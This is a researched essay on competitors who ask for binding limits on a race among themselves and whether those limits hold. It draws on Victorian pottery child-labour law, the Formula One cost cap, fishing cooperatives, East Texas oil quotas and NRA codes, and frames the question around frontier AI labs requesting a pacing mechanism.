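# When racing firms ask to be regulated, and whether the restraint holds

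## Why would competitors ask to be bound?

Companies mostly lobby against regulation, but competitors sometimes ask government to restrict all of them at once. They usually do so because they are in a race, where each firm gains by doing more of something even though all of them would be better off if all did less. A firm that stops alone loses business to the rest, so some firms ask for a binding constraint, which is a limit backed by an authority that can check compliance and punish violations. In 2026 the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, asked governments for a pacing mechanism, a set of rules and checks that would limit how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. Their request is why it matters now what earlier competitors did once they had the limit they asked for.

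In an early case, twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, sent the government a memorial (a formal petition) about the children in their own workshops. Marx quotes it in *Capital Volume One* from the 1863 report of the Children's Employment Commission. The firms deplored the evils of child labour, but wrote that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" and concluded that they needed legislation. The minister H. A. Bruce told the House of Commons in June 1864 that they had reached this conclusion because only a portion of the employers would ever consent to such an agreement (Hansard, *Bill 55 Second Reading*). Marx dates the memorial to early 1863, but it is probably a little older, because Bruce said that the signatories urged the government to appoint a commission, and the commission was already at work in 1862.

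According to Bruce, the signatories acknowledged that work at so young an age stunted children's growth and often led to consumption and distortion of the spine. About 4,500 children between eight and twelve worked in the potteries. Their day lasted eleven or twelve hours under the best masters and up to fourteen under the worst. Some spent it carrying moulded clay into stove rooms heated to 120 or 130 degrees.

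Ernst von Plener explains in *The English Factory Legislation* (1873) that many wealthy manufacturers had already built schools and cut children's hours, but could afford this only if competitors had no cheaper way to produce. Employers in other trades described a similar problem to the commission. Cooksley's of Bristol, a maker of nails and chain, adopted factory hours voluntarily, then found neighbouring works enticing its boys to work for them after six in the evening. J. Simpson, a London paper-box maker, said that he felt restless at night after closing, in case others were working later and getting his orders, and that he would sign any petition for a law.

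Conscience alone doesn't explain all this, since a rule that costs a small rival more than it costs Wedgwood is also good business. But small firms sometimes ask for regulation too. Marx reports that in Blackburn in 1871, the smaller mill-owners, who were losing ground to larger ones, urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

### What the potters got

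The Factory Acts Extension Act of 1864 put the potteries and several other trades, such as match-making, under the rules that already governed textile mills. According to UK Parliament's summary of the earlier legislation, the main limit for children was six and a half hours' work a day, with three hours' schooling. Women and young people from thirteen to eighteen could work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half off for meals. The Bill also required ventilation and a fresh coat of limewash every fourteen months. It gave employers time to adjust by, for instance, letting them treat twelve-year-olds as young persons for the first thirty months and work them the longer day.

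The firms' memorial had instead sought a ban on all employment under the age of ten, according to Viscount Ingestre, who spoke for them in the debate. He opposed the half-time system, under which children from the age of eight split the day between work and school. Alderman Copeland, himself a manufacturer, wanted the same ban and then a limit of seven and a half hours. Others preferred the rules for mines, which allowed full-time work from ten. The firms' proposal was stricter than the Bill on the youngest children but looser on the rest, and it would have spared employers from finding two sets of children for each day's work. Ingestre wanted to send the Bill to a select committee, which the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, thought would probably delay it by a year. The Bill passed its second reading without a division, The Spectator reported, and the half-time system was extended to the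 potteries.

The evidence on enforcement is encouraging but narrow. Factory inspectors, whom Marx quotes, reported that the Act had "whitewashed and cleansed upwards of 200 workshops" employing 27,800 people. Many of these had not been cleaned for twenty years, and some had never been cleaned. Pottery manufacturers had protested that the nature of the work made the rules impossible to follow. Within sixteen months they had stopped objecting, and firms had new drying stoves that ran cooler and burned less fuel, and a faster way of preparing clay. Exports in 1865 exceeded the average of the previous three years by £138,628, though one good year could have many causes. All of this concerns walls, air and machinery. A child kept twenty minutes late is much easier to hide from an inspector than an unwashed wall, so the clean workshops are only weak evidence that employers kept to the legal hours.

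### Hockey helmets and a two-firm race

The economist Thomas Schelling found the same structure in ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a Newsweek report on Teddy Green, a Boston player who had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Players still went without helmets, some out of vanity and some because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Don Awrey told Newsweek after seeing Green that he was going to start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he did not. Another player said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. If the league made them do it, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who vote by secret ballot almost always favour a helmet rule.

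A small example with numbers shows why good intentions fail in this way. Two firms share sales of 100, so each starts with 50. Each may spend 10 on a campaign that takes 20 of the other's sales. If both do it, the gains cancel and each is simply out the 10. What each firm keeps, after paying for any campaign, looks like this (firm A's figure comes first):

| | B refrains | B spends |
|---|---|---|
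| **A refrains** | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| **A spends** | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

If firm A expects firm B to refrain from spending, A gets 60 by spending and 50 by refraining. If A expects B to spend, A gets 40 by spending and 30 by refraining. Either way, A is 10 better off spending. B faces the same payoffs, so both spend and each ends up with 40. Both would vote for a ban because it would give each of them 50, so a firm can spend heavily on the race and still sincerely want to end it.

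Schelling distinguishes this problem from those where an improvement enforces itself once everyone expects it. When all drivers keep to the left, for example, nobody wants to drive on the right. In the two-firm race, each firm is just as tempted to spend after both have agreed to stop, so the agreement needs coercion or an enforceable contract. With more than two competitors, he adds, it also matters how many must hold back for them to benefit. In some races a large minority can gain by restraining itself, even though free riders gain more, while in others everyone must hold back.

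### What a ban needs in order to last

The same numbers give three conditions for a ban to survive.

The penalty must make cheating unprofitable. A firm that secretly spends 10 still takes 20, so a breach earns it 10. The chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed that 10, so the penalty must be above 20 if inspectors catch half of all breaches. If they catch one in ten, it must be above 100, which is more than the two firms' entire sales. In Victorian Britain, some mill-owners ran their machines a few minutes past each legal stopping time, and von Plener puts the gain at 340 minutes a week, or 27 working days a year. One inspector, Leonard Horner, proposed fines at least equal to the profit from the offence. That was an improvement, but if inspectors catch only half the offenders, a fine equal to the profit takes back only half of what cheating earns.

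A ban benefits the firms it binds only if competitors outside it don't take too much of their business. Each firm has 50 under the ban and 40 in the race, so the ban is worth 10 to each. If a third firm outside the ban takes more than 10 from each of them, both would do better to drop the ban and fight for the sales, assuming that fighting would win them back. Schelling's extreme case is whaling, where if enough vessels hunt without limit, whalers who restrain themselves won't gain from it, however many of them there are. The Children's Employment Commission similarly worried that leaving small workshops exempt would be unfair to larger employers, draw children away to the unregulated workshops, and cause more of them to open. In 1867 Parliament passed one Act for the remaining factories with 50 or more workers and another for the small workshops.

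The third condition is that no activity outside the rule offers the same gain. If the ban covers only advertising, but free gifts also cost 10 and take 20, both firms switch to gifts and are back at 40. A weaker substitute still restarts the race but does less damage. If gifts cost 4 and take 6, each firm gains 2 by offering them, so both do, and each ends with 46. Because that is more than 40, both would still vote to keep the ban.

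The 1847 law on textile mills had a gap of this sort. It limited women and young people to ten hours' work but let employers spread those hours over a fifteen-hour span. Employers staggered the shifts so that the mill kept running and an inspector could hardly tell how long each person had worked. In February 1850 a court ruled this lawful. Von Plener records that manufacturers who had held back quickly copied their competitors. Parliament closed the gap that August by fixing a single working day.

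### Keeping the limit and serving the public

Four terms describe what can happen after a firm asks for a limit. Follow-through means that the firm supports the actual rule and obeys it once it applies. Defection means that the firm breaks the rule or works to weaken or repeal it. Capture means that the rule or regulator comes to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. Displacement means that the race continues in an activity the rule does not cover.

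Real cases do not always sort neatly. The potters' opposition to half-time looks like defection if the request was for "a law", and like consistency if it was for the particular law in the memorial. Henry Grenfell, one of the MPs who took their side, said that they would do their utmost to make either version work. On balance I̶

ngestre and his allies look more like hard bargainers than defectors, since they argued over the terms and never asked Parliament to drop the Bill.

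Displacement was already visible in the mines. A law of 1860 barred boys of ten and eleven from the pits unless they could read and write. A school inspector in Northumberland found hardly any boys of that age underground, but hardly any in school either, because they had gone into work that the law did not cover. The Bill for the potteries Act left out bricks and plain tiles, as the London Miner and Workman Advocate's *Extension of the Factory acts* noted in April 1864. A year later, according to Hansard, an MP asked the Home Secretary about a factory inspector's report on excessive child labour in the clay yards of South Staffordshire. This shows a gap in the law, but not that children had moved from the potteries into the work it left uncovered.

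A limit of this kind can hold perfectly and still harm the public. Schelling warns in a footnote that for people caught in such a race, "organizing a disciplined choice is their problem, not necessarily ours." They may be conspirators setting up a monopoly. In the two-firm example, if each firm spends its 10 on advertising that merely cancels out the rival's, a ban saves 20 that did customers no good. If the 10 is instead a price cut, the firms' payoffs are exactly the same and they want the ban just as much, but customers lose the 20 that the firms save.

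In the potteries, regulation fairly clearly benefited the public, or at least the people who breathed the workshop air. It probably benefited the larger firms too. Marx argued that the Factory Acts sped up the decline of small masters by requiring more capital, and that could be true even though the Acts also benefited children.

### Which cases survive to be compared

This report compares the potters mainly with oil producers, cigarette makers, airlines, chemical companies and whalers. It includes these industries because competitors in each sought or accepted a common limit, and because enough evidence survives to trace what they did afterwards. The second criterion favours requests that became law, since these leave debates, inspectors' reports and court cases, while a request that a minister ignored may leave only a letter in a file. Simpson's offer to sign any petition survives only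 because a commission happened to be taking evidence.

So the cases cannot show how often such requests succeed. They probably also over-represent limits that suited powerful firms, since those had the best chance of becoming law, and this may make industry support look more dependable than it is. They are better suited to comparing only competitors who got a limit, to see what distinguished those who kept to it from those who broke it or turned it to their own advantage.

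## Why not simply agree among themselves?

The Staffordshire potters had concluded that no agreement among employers would hold, so they asked for a law. Other competitors have tried an agreement first, with mixed results. Formula One's racing teams agreed to limit their spending, but within three years two of the richest had left the teams' association in a dispute over the pact. Four fishing companies on the American west coast divided up their catch in one afternoon, and the arrangement was still in place ten years later. The fishing companies had a large advantage, because the government had already capped their combined catch and made it expensive for anyone else to join in.

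### Formula One's two spending limits

A Formula One team can build a faster car by outspending its rivals, so teams compete on spending. *How Mosley's legacy is still ruling F1* describes March 2009 as the height of this spending race. Max Mosley, then president of the FIA, the sport's governing body, wanted to stop the sport from becoming unaffordable, and the FIA proposed a budget cap. The teams resisted, and their association threatened to boycott the 2010 season and run its own championship, but the two sides came to terms in late June, according to Motor Authority's *Ferrari and Red Bull quit Formula 1 Teams Association*. The dispute led to the Resource Restriction Agreement, a voluntary pact in which the teams agreed to limit their own costs.

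In December 2011 Red Bull, then world champions, and Ferrari left the association after the teams failed to agree on cost-cutting measures. RNZ reported that this left it with nine of the sport's twelve teams. Both teams said they still believed in controlling costs, and Ferrari promised to help make the agreement "more effective and efficient". RaceFans found this hard to believe from teams that had just left the body best placed to agree on further cuts.

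They may have meant it, but a rich team has less reason than a poor one to want a limit, since it can expect to win a spending race more often than it loses. Leaving was also easy, because Red Bull and Ferrari could resign from the association and still race the next season.

The FIA eventually got its cost cap, which limited each team to $145 million for 2021, according to F1i's *FIA hits Red Bull with $7M fine for 2021 cost cap breach*. The FIA is a private body, and no government wrote or enforces this limit. The cap still counts as binding because the FIA, which is not a competitor, checks the accounts, sets the penalties and governs the championship that the teams want to win.

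Each of the ten teams had to file its accounts for the season by 31 March 2022, and the FIA's Cost Cap Administration then reviewed them. Williams missed the deadline, reported itself and paid $25,000, according to Formula 1's *Timeline*. In October the FIA announced that Aston Martin and Red Bull had broken the reporting rules and that Red Bull had also overspent. It classed the overspend as minor, meaning less than 5% of the cap.

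Red Bull exceeded the cost cap by £1,864,000, or 1.6%, in the season when its driver Max Verstappen won his first title. It had also failed to claim a UK tax credit of £1.4 million, and Sports Illustrated's *Red Bull, FIA Agreement Details Released After F1 Cost Cap Breach* (2022) puts the breach at only about $500,000 after accounting for that credit. The team accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its aerodynamic testing. According to Motor Sport's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing* (2022), this left it with 101 wind tunnel runs and 630 computer simulations a month in early 2023, against 120 and 750 for Ferrari. The penalty accounted for about 11 runs and 70 simulations of that monthly gap, and the rest came from rules that already gave the leading team less testing.

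The fine was more than three times the full overspend, so it would deter a team that cared only about money, provided the FIA caught at least one breach in three. But teams overspend to win championships, and a title may be worth far more than $7 million. The FIA could have deducted points, possibly giving Lewis Hamilton the 2021 title, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Red Bull fined more than 6million over breach of F1 financial rules* (2022). By settling, Red Bull avoided that risk and gave up its right to appeal. McLaren's chief executive, Zak Brown, had written to the FIA that a financial breach "constitutes cheating", but the FIA did not accuse Red Bull of bad faith.

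The penalty was arguably too light, but the outcome was still very different from 2011, when a dispute about spending ended with two teams leaving. The 2022 dispute ended with a published figure and a fine, and Red Bull stayed in.

### How four companies ended a race to fish

Many fisheries have a similar race. The government sets a total catch for the year, opens the season, and closes it once the fleet has landed the total. If one boat leaves a fish, another takes it. Owners therefore buy more engine power and netting than the catch requires, fish through storms, and process the fish in a hurry. The season gets shorter as a result. A limit on the total catch can protect the fish, but it doesn't slow the boats and may speed them up.

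Pacific whiting is a soft white fish that processors mostly turn into surimi, the paste in imitation crab. American factory trawlers, which catch fish and process it on board, entered this fishery in 1990. Sylvia, Munro Mann and Pugmire report in *Achievements of the Pacific whiting conservation cooperative* that the season had lasted eight months until then. In 1991 it lasted less than three, and in the years before 1998 the at-sea fleet finished in 18 to 34 days.

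In 1996 the industry negotiated a division of the quota. After a share for the Makah tribe, 42% went to boats supplying plants on shore, 24% to motherships (processing ships that buy from smaller boats), and 34% to factory trawlers. Four companies owned all ten licensed factory trawlers. Congress had just barred new schemes that gave individual boats their own quotas, so regulators could not divide the 34% among the trawlers. The companies decided to divide it themselves.

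Agreeing among themselves was legally risky. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit output, prices or innovation, and four companies proposed to agree on how much each would catch. *Fishing for Pollock in a Sea of Change* (Strong and Criddle, 2013) reports that one of them, the meat producer Tyson, was wary after antitrust problems in its poultry business. So before going ahead, the companies asked the Justice Department whether it would sue. Their lawyers' letter, *Whiting Conservation Cooperative Request For Business Review Letter* (Mundt MacGregor, 1997), estimated a likely productivity gain of 18% to 24%. The draft contract covered only catching. It forbade members to coordinate on processing, marketing or sales, with expulsion as the penalty, and barred them from moving their spare ships into the mothership business.

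The Justice Department approved the plan on 20 May 1997. It explained in *Justice Department Approves Fish Catchers/Processors Proposal to Allocate Amongst Themselves* (1997) that the government had already fixed the total catch, so dividing it up was unlikely to harm competition. Supply could rise if slower work got more food out of each fish. The four companies then settled their shares in an afternoon, mainly by past catch. They hired a private firm to track every ship's catch, put full-time observers on board before federal rules required any, and agreed to pay penalties for exceeding a share.

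### Pollock needed an Act of Congress

The same companies wanted a similar arrangement for Alaska pollock, a much larger fishery that supplies fish sticks and fast-food sandwiches. Strong and Criddle describe how the factory trawler owners offered in 1998 to give up 4% of the catch to the shore plants in exchange for a separate quota that they could divide among themselves. The regional fishery council gave the shore plants the 4% but refused the separate quota.

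Meanwhile, Tyson and another American company, Trident, were backing a Senate bill to push foreign-owned and foreign-rebuilt ships out of the fishery. The bill would have done the most harm to their biggest competitor, American Seafoods, which had a Norwegian owner. The American Fisheries Act of October 1998 was a compromise between these camps. It named the ships that could take part and closed the fishery to newcomers. It also removed nine factory trawlers and paid compensation from $20 million of federal money and a $75 million loan, which the shore sector would repay through a levy on its catch. American Seafoods received $90 million for its ships. The act raised the shore sector's share of the main quota from 35% to half and allowed cooperatives.

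The factory trawlers formed their cooperative in time for the 1999 season. The Department of Justice (2000) later cleared it on the same reasoning as for whiting, though it reserved the right to sue if the agreement harmed competition. The table also uses figures from *American Fisheries Act Produces Benefits* (2000) by GAO, Congress's audit office, and *Pollock Conservation Cooperative* (2010) by Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that praises the scheme.

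| | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiting season, factory trawlers | 18–34 days | 82–197 days | Sylvia and colleagues |
| Whiting surimi as a share of the catch | 17.2% | 24% in 1998 | Sylvia and colleagues |
| Whiting factory trawlers in use | 10 | 7 in 1998 | Sylvia and colleagues |
| Pollock season | 74 days in 1998 | 285 days in 2009 | Environmental Defense Fund |
| Pollock product as a share of the catch | 19.5% | 30% | Environmental Defense Fund |
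| Pollock factory trawlers in use | 29 in 1998 | 14 in summer and autumn 1999 | Strong and Criddle; GAO |

The cooperatives did not cause all of this. The Act removed nine of the fifteen pollock trawlers that stopped fishing, and owners chose to idle the other six. Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the result. GAO relied on interviews with the industry for its finding that fishing had become safer, and a research centre named after the pollock cooperative paid to produce Strong and Criddle's book.

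The whiting fishery offers a better test, because the motherships and the shore-based boats fished the same stock in the same years and went on racing. They too had a fixed share of the quota and a limited number of licences. Sylvia and colleagues think there were too many participants to reach an agreement. In 2006 the shore sector had 37 boats and 12 processors, and the two groups had different interests. The comparison also weakens one of the cooperative's claims. The cooperative reported that its accidental catch of yellowtail rockfish had fallen by more than 60%, but the sectors still racing also cut theirs a lot.

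### What the cooperatives depended on

The whiting cooperative was fragile even with four members, since any of them could end it by leaving, and outsiders also threatened it. In late 2006 the owners of another trawler, the Starbound, bought the permits needed to enter the fishery, and Sylvia and colleagues expected its arrival to bring the race back. The regional council asked the federal government for an emergency rule against newcomers. It was acting on a request from the shore-based industry, which complained that ships from the pollock fishery were moving into whiting. This displacement occurred because some pollock boats had time to fish elsewhere once they no longer had to race. The 1998 Act capped what pollock ships could take of other species to limit this problem, but the rules to protect the west coast fisheries were still unfinished eight years later.

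Regulators gave a cooperative in an Alaskan salmon fishery one portion of the catch and left the rest to fishermen who preferred to work alone. *Overcoming the common pool problem through voluntary cooperation* puts the gains at 25% or more, but two of the independents sued, and their lawsuit ended the cooperative. The Pollock Conservation Cooperative, whose membership Congress had closed by law, lasted much longer and was still publishing annual reports for 2019.

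Whiting and pollock could have been picked as examples because they worked. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, studied 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares, which give each participant a secure portion of the total catch. They matched each fishery with a similar one that had no catch shares and compared how season length changed in each after the switch, so that a price rise or bad winter affecting both would cancel out. Using a single model of all the fisheries and a meta-analysis of the 39 separate estimates, they found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen seasons on average.

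Not every fishery slowed down. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith note in *Slowing the race to fish* that some already had rules that stretched the season. To their surprise, the season became significantly shorter in a few others. These fisheries tended to be for low-value fish that boats catch alongside other species, and crews may have hurried through them to save time for the valuable ones. The study is good evidence that dividing up a limit slows a race. But catch shares divide a total that regulators have already set, so the study offers little evidence on whether competitors could agree on the total themselves, which is closer to what the Formula One teams attempted.

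### When a pact to slow down is a cartel

Antitrust law makes such agreements harder, sometimes rightly. In the 1960s car exhaust caused about 60% of American air pollution, according to Time's *Autos*, and the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce it. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had instead cooperated in "hindering and delaying" the devices since as early as 1953.

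A pollution device adds to the price of a car, but few buyers will pay extra for it because the cleaner air goes to everyone. If one company develops a device that works, though, regulators can require it from all of them. Each carmaker therefore had reason to fear that another would develop one first, and a promise that nobody would hurry removed that fear. The race was costly for the companies, like the one for whiting, but people breathing the air in Los Angeles stood to benefit from it.

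No court ruled on whether the charge was true. The companies settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial, paying no fine and admitting nothing. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). Fifteen states took their own case against the carmakers to the Supreme Court in 1970. When the Justice Department and the companies agreed in 1981 not to renew the decree's restrictions, the court withdrew its approval because they had not provided a required statement on how the change would affect competition.

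If the allegation was right, official encouragement to cooperate did not protect the public, because the companies themselves decided what their cooperation would slow down. The whiting companies had much less room to do this. The government had already set the total catch, and the draft contract they showed the Justice Department in advance did not change it. Competitors who want to make less of something, or to develop it later, can't offer that reassurance unless someone else sets the limit, which is one reason the frontier labs' bid for an antitrust exemption is contentious.

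## What stops cheating once the limit is law?

In the 1930s, Texas oil producers and American manufacturers got public limits on competition they considered ruinous. The oil producers got state quotas on how much each well could pump, and the manufacturers got hundreds of industry codes under the National Recovery Administration (NRA). Firms cheated on both, often openly. By 1935 the codes had collapsed, but the oil quotas had federal enforcement that lasted for decades.

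### The race to drain East Texas

Under the rule of capture, American law gave oil to whoever pumped it out of the ground. Oil flows underground towards a working well, so a company that left its oil in the ground could lose it to a neighbour. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) describes the waste that followed. Fast pumping used up the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface, leaving much of the oil trapped. A federal board estimated in the 1920s that competitive pumping recovered only 20–25% of the oil in a field, against 85–90% with controlled pumping. On the Hendrick field in West Texas, companies drilled a $57,000 well on every 10 acres, when one for every 80 acres would have been enough.

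In October 1930 a 71-year-old prospector, C. M. "Dad" Joiner, struck oil in East Texas. The field was 43 miles long and the largest yet found, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. Thousands of small operators rushed in because the oil was shallow and a well cost only about $26,000. By August 1931, during the Depression, the field was producing 738,035 barrels a day. The price of a barrel had fallen from $3.50 to a few cents, while producing one cost about 80 cents. One operator complained that he got ten cents for a barrel of oil and paid fifteen for a bowl of chili. Some operators pumped even more to recover some of the lost money.

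### Quotas, soldiers and hot oil

The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, first tried to limit the field to 90,000 barrels a day in April 1931. Small operators obtained a court order that blocked the limit. The commission tried again in July, but a federal judge ruled that it could restrict production only to prevent physical waste, not to support the price. The commission also had only one engineer and no geologists, and some of its inspectors took bribes.

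On 14 August about 1,200 producers met in Tyler and voted unanimously to ask Governor Ross Sterling to declare martial law. Three days later he ordered in 1,100 National Guard soldiers, and by noon the next day the whole field had stopped pumping. In September the commission set a limit of 400,000 barrels a day for the field and 225 for each well. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports that the price jumped almost overnight from 2 cents to 85 cents.

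The higher price made cheating more profitable. Operators pumped more than their quotas and smuggled this "hot oil" out of the state, and some leases had bypass pipes running to refineries. In February 1932 a federal judge ruled that Sterling had no right to impose martial law, so the soldiers could keep the peace but could no longer enforce quotas. Operators met inspectors with shotguns. Over the year, the courts blocked all 19 of the commission's quota orders.

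Even so, 90% of East Texas operators signed a request in June 1932 to bring back the quotas. In November the legislature passed the Market Demand Act, which let the commission limit output to what the market would take. The price rose from 10 cents to 85 cents again, and then cheating and court orders brought it back down. By May 1933 oil was selling for 4 cents, and the field's output had reached a record 1,074,180 barrels a day. The trade press estimated illegal production at about 103,000 barrels a day in one week of February 1933, and a week later its estimates ranged from 91,000 to 150,000 barrels a day. These are rough guesses, because people selling hot oil had reason not to keep records.

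Some of the operators who signed the request were probably also selling hot oil, since they could want a limit for everyone and still be tempted to break it. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, Harold Ickes, the federal interior secretary, suspected the oil companies of calling for quotas while buying hot oil at low prices.

### Which producers wanted quotas

Libecap and Wiggins studied five large fields in Texas and Oklahoma to find out why some producers controlled their output and others did not. They measured each field's concentration as the number of equal-sized firms that would be equally concentrated. To calculate this, they squared each firm's share of the wells, added up the squares and divided one by the total. A field where one company owns 70% of the wells and three others own 10% each counts as 1.9 firms, because squaring the shares gives the largest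 company most of the weight.

| Field | Equivalent number of equal-sized firms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Private agreement within two months; full compliance |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Private agreement within a month; later violations led to state control |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | No private agreement; full compliance under state control |
| Seminole | 14.0 | No private agreement; full compliance under state control |
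| East Texas | 64.6 | No private agreement; compliance only under the army in 1931 and federal rules in 1933 |

Drilling costs do not explain the pattern. Yates and East Texas had the cheapest wells, but their results differed the most. Oklahoma City is a useful case because its number of firms changed over time. As drilling spread into the city's small building plots, 57 more firms arrived, most with fewer than five wells, and the agreement fell apart. Five fields are too few to show exactly how many firms it takes for an agreement to fail. East Texas was also unusual because it was so large and opened during the Depression.

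The pattern arose because large and small producers bore different shares of the damage. A company with 60% of a field suffers most of the pressure loss its own pumping causes, while one with 1% passes nearly all of it on to its neighbours and also draws in some of their oil. In one East Texas lawsuit, seven firms with a combined 94 acres were producing 50,000 barrels a day, or about 500 barrels an acre, when the field average was 10.

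At a meeting of 20 Seminole operators in 1927, the 16 who voted to restrain drilling owned 73% of the field's wells. Three of the four opponents had two of the 447 wells between them. In East Texas, Libecap and Wiggins identified more than 50 firms that had sued over the quotas or broken them between 1931 and 1933, and only one was among the 24 largest. This is strong evidence about who pumped above quota, but these lists would miss a large company that obeyed its own quota and bought oil that others had pumped above theirs. At least two of the largest, Humble and Gulf, tried to avoid buying such oil in 1931. They offered higher prices to producers who complied and refused to buy from those who did not.

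### What it cost to win over the small producers

Large companies would have gained most from quotas based on acreage, which would have stopped small firms from draining their neighbours. To get small firms to accept any limit, regulators often gave each well a quota instead. A small firm could then increase its share by drilling another well.

At 85 cents a barrel, a new East Texas well with a quota of 225 barrels a day brought in about $190 a day before running costs and royalties. If the price held, that would cover the $26,000 cost of drilling in under five months. But the field's total output was capped, so each new well reduced the quota for all the others. Over the next year and a half, operators drilled an average of 110 wells a week, and by December 1932 the quota had fallen to 37 barrels a well. With about 10,000 wells, the field's total was 370,000 barrels a day, close to the limit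 set in 1931.

Texas law also guaranteed 40 barrels a day to old, high-cost wells that needed pumps. Once the ordinary quota fell below that, owners of wells that flowed without a pump spent $3,500 to install one and qualify for the larger allowance. A congressional committee later reported that the quota rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas, which would have cost about $600 million. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the whole field.

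Even after the concession, small firms kept breaking the quotas and suing over them. The equal division also became a legal problem. In *People's Petroleum Producers v. Smith* (1932), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas pointed to the equal quotas per well and to the "enormous and constantly increasing disproportion" between what the field could produce and what it was allowed to. In December the commission switched to a formula that also included acreage, pressure and how much each well could produce.

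### A checkpoint at the state line

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, which created the industry codes, also banned moving hot oil between states. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (January 1935). The vote was eight to one, according to Oxford University Press (2013), and the majority ruled that Congress had handed the president its own power to make law. Congress passed a replacement for the ban in less than seven weeks.

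The Connally Hot Oil Act of 22 February 1935 left Texas to decide how much each well could produce, while the federal government controlled shipments out of the state. Jasinski (2010), in *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935*, explains that the president could require a certificate of clearance for petroleum and petroleum products crossing a state line, so refining hot oil into petrol did not make it legal to ship. Violators faced a fine of up to $2,000 and up to six months in prison, and the government could seize the oil.

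A Federal Tender Board in Kilgore, in the middle of the East Texas field, processed companies' requests to ship oil. The National Archives' *Records of the United States Geologic Survey* describes how the board worked with the Railroad Commission to inspect wells and identify violators, who were then prosecuted in federal court. Inspectors previously had to catch an operator pumping too much at one of thousands of wells, but now a company needed permission before it could ship the oil. A later hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives noted that a federal appeals court had applied the ban even to oil a state had confiscated, so that oil could not legally leave the state.

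Many independent producers strongly opposed the Act, but four federal courts upheld it in 1937 and Congress made it permanent. In 1963 the Act's enforcement office was still in Kilgore. The interstate system of oil quotas lasted until 1972, according to *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (Libecap and Smith, 2001).

Output from the oil fields provides some evidence that the quotas worked, which the survival of the regulatory system alone would not show. Libecap and Wiggins cite a comparison of 20 fields in four states, half discovered before formal regulation and half after. Fifteen years after discovery, the older fields were producing 8.6% of their peak output and the newer ones 73.9%. The newer fields may have been better ones, and holding down peak output raises later output as a share of the peak. Still, the gap is so large that the quotas probably slowed production substantially.

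### How an NRA code worked

Manufacturers were asking for legal protection from competition before Franklin Roosevelt became president. In 1931 Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations coordinate production under federal supervision. As Kirat and Marty explain, supporters of such plans pointed to the War Industries Board of the First World War, when government and large companies had coordinated production. Trade associations wanted legal security because their exchanges of information could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. According to Phenomenal World's *The First New Deal* (2024), the new Act was meant to contain destructive competition and below-cost pricing.

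Each industry wrote its own code, which became law once the president signed it. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, count 765 codes, including supplements. In exchange for relief from competition, every industry had to raise wages. More than 400 codes required firms to file their prices and give notice of any change, so that competitors could respond. The steel code banned new furnaces, and the fishing tackle code banned sales below the "reasonable cost of production and distribution". The ice code forbade firms to entice away each other's workers.

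A violation could bring a fine of up to $500, six months in prison, or both, and each day counted as a separate offence. But Hugh Johnson, who ran the NRA, disliked taking firms to court and relied mainly on the Blue Eagle, an emblem that complying businesses could display in their windows and advertisements. The government asked consumers to buy only from firms that had it, and Johnson said that losing it would be worse than "any puny fine".

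Taylor and Klein express a firm's decision as an inequality. It obeys the code as long as

(chance of losing the emblem × business lost) + (chance of prosecution × penalty) ≥ extra profit from cheating + cost of obeying

The cost of obeying is mostly the higher wages. The government can get firms to obey with few prosecutions as long as customers care a great deal about the emblem. If customers stop caring, firms must face a real chance of prosecution instead.

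### The compliance crisis

Customers did stop caring about the Blue Eagle. Taylor and Klein looked at 200 newspaper advertisements a week. The share displaying the emblem peaked at 44% in the autumn of 1933, then fell to about 22% by January 1934 and 5% a year later. The local compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned in December 1933 because Washington would not act on its cases. The board estimated that only 30% of the city's firms were obeying their codes, though almost all of them displayed the emblem.

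Complaints about violations of the trade rules rose sharply in April and May 1934. By the time the system ended, the NRA's offices had processed 155,102 complaints of all kinds. They passed 7,136 to the national board in Washington, which sent 2,064 to the lawyers, and only 564 reached a court. That is fewer than four complaints in a thousand. At those odds, a single $500 fine would deter only cheating worth less than $2. Some complaints were unfounded, and some violators had to pay back wages without going to court, so the real deterrent was a little stronger.

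Taylor and Klein argue that the chance of punishment had been low all along and that firms only gradually realised it. David Mason, who administered the lumber code, said that most firms in his industry complied for many months because they feared the consequences of breaking it. When the first violators went unpunished, they became "more brazen" and encouraged their neighbours to join them. A few late prosecutions failed to restore the fear.

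The statistics fit this account. In monthly data from 66 industries, output grew more slowly when the Blue Eagle was more common in advertisements, as expected if firms were limiting production. There were also fewer complaints about trade rules in those months, with a correlation of −0.61. But Taylor and Klein acknowledge that firms may have dropped the emblem because the codes were already failing. The lumber industry's story is therefore more convincing than the correlation.

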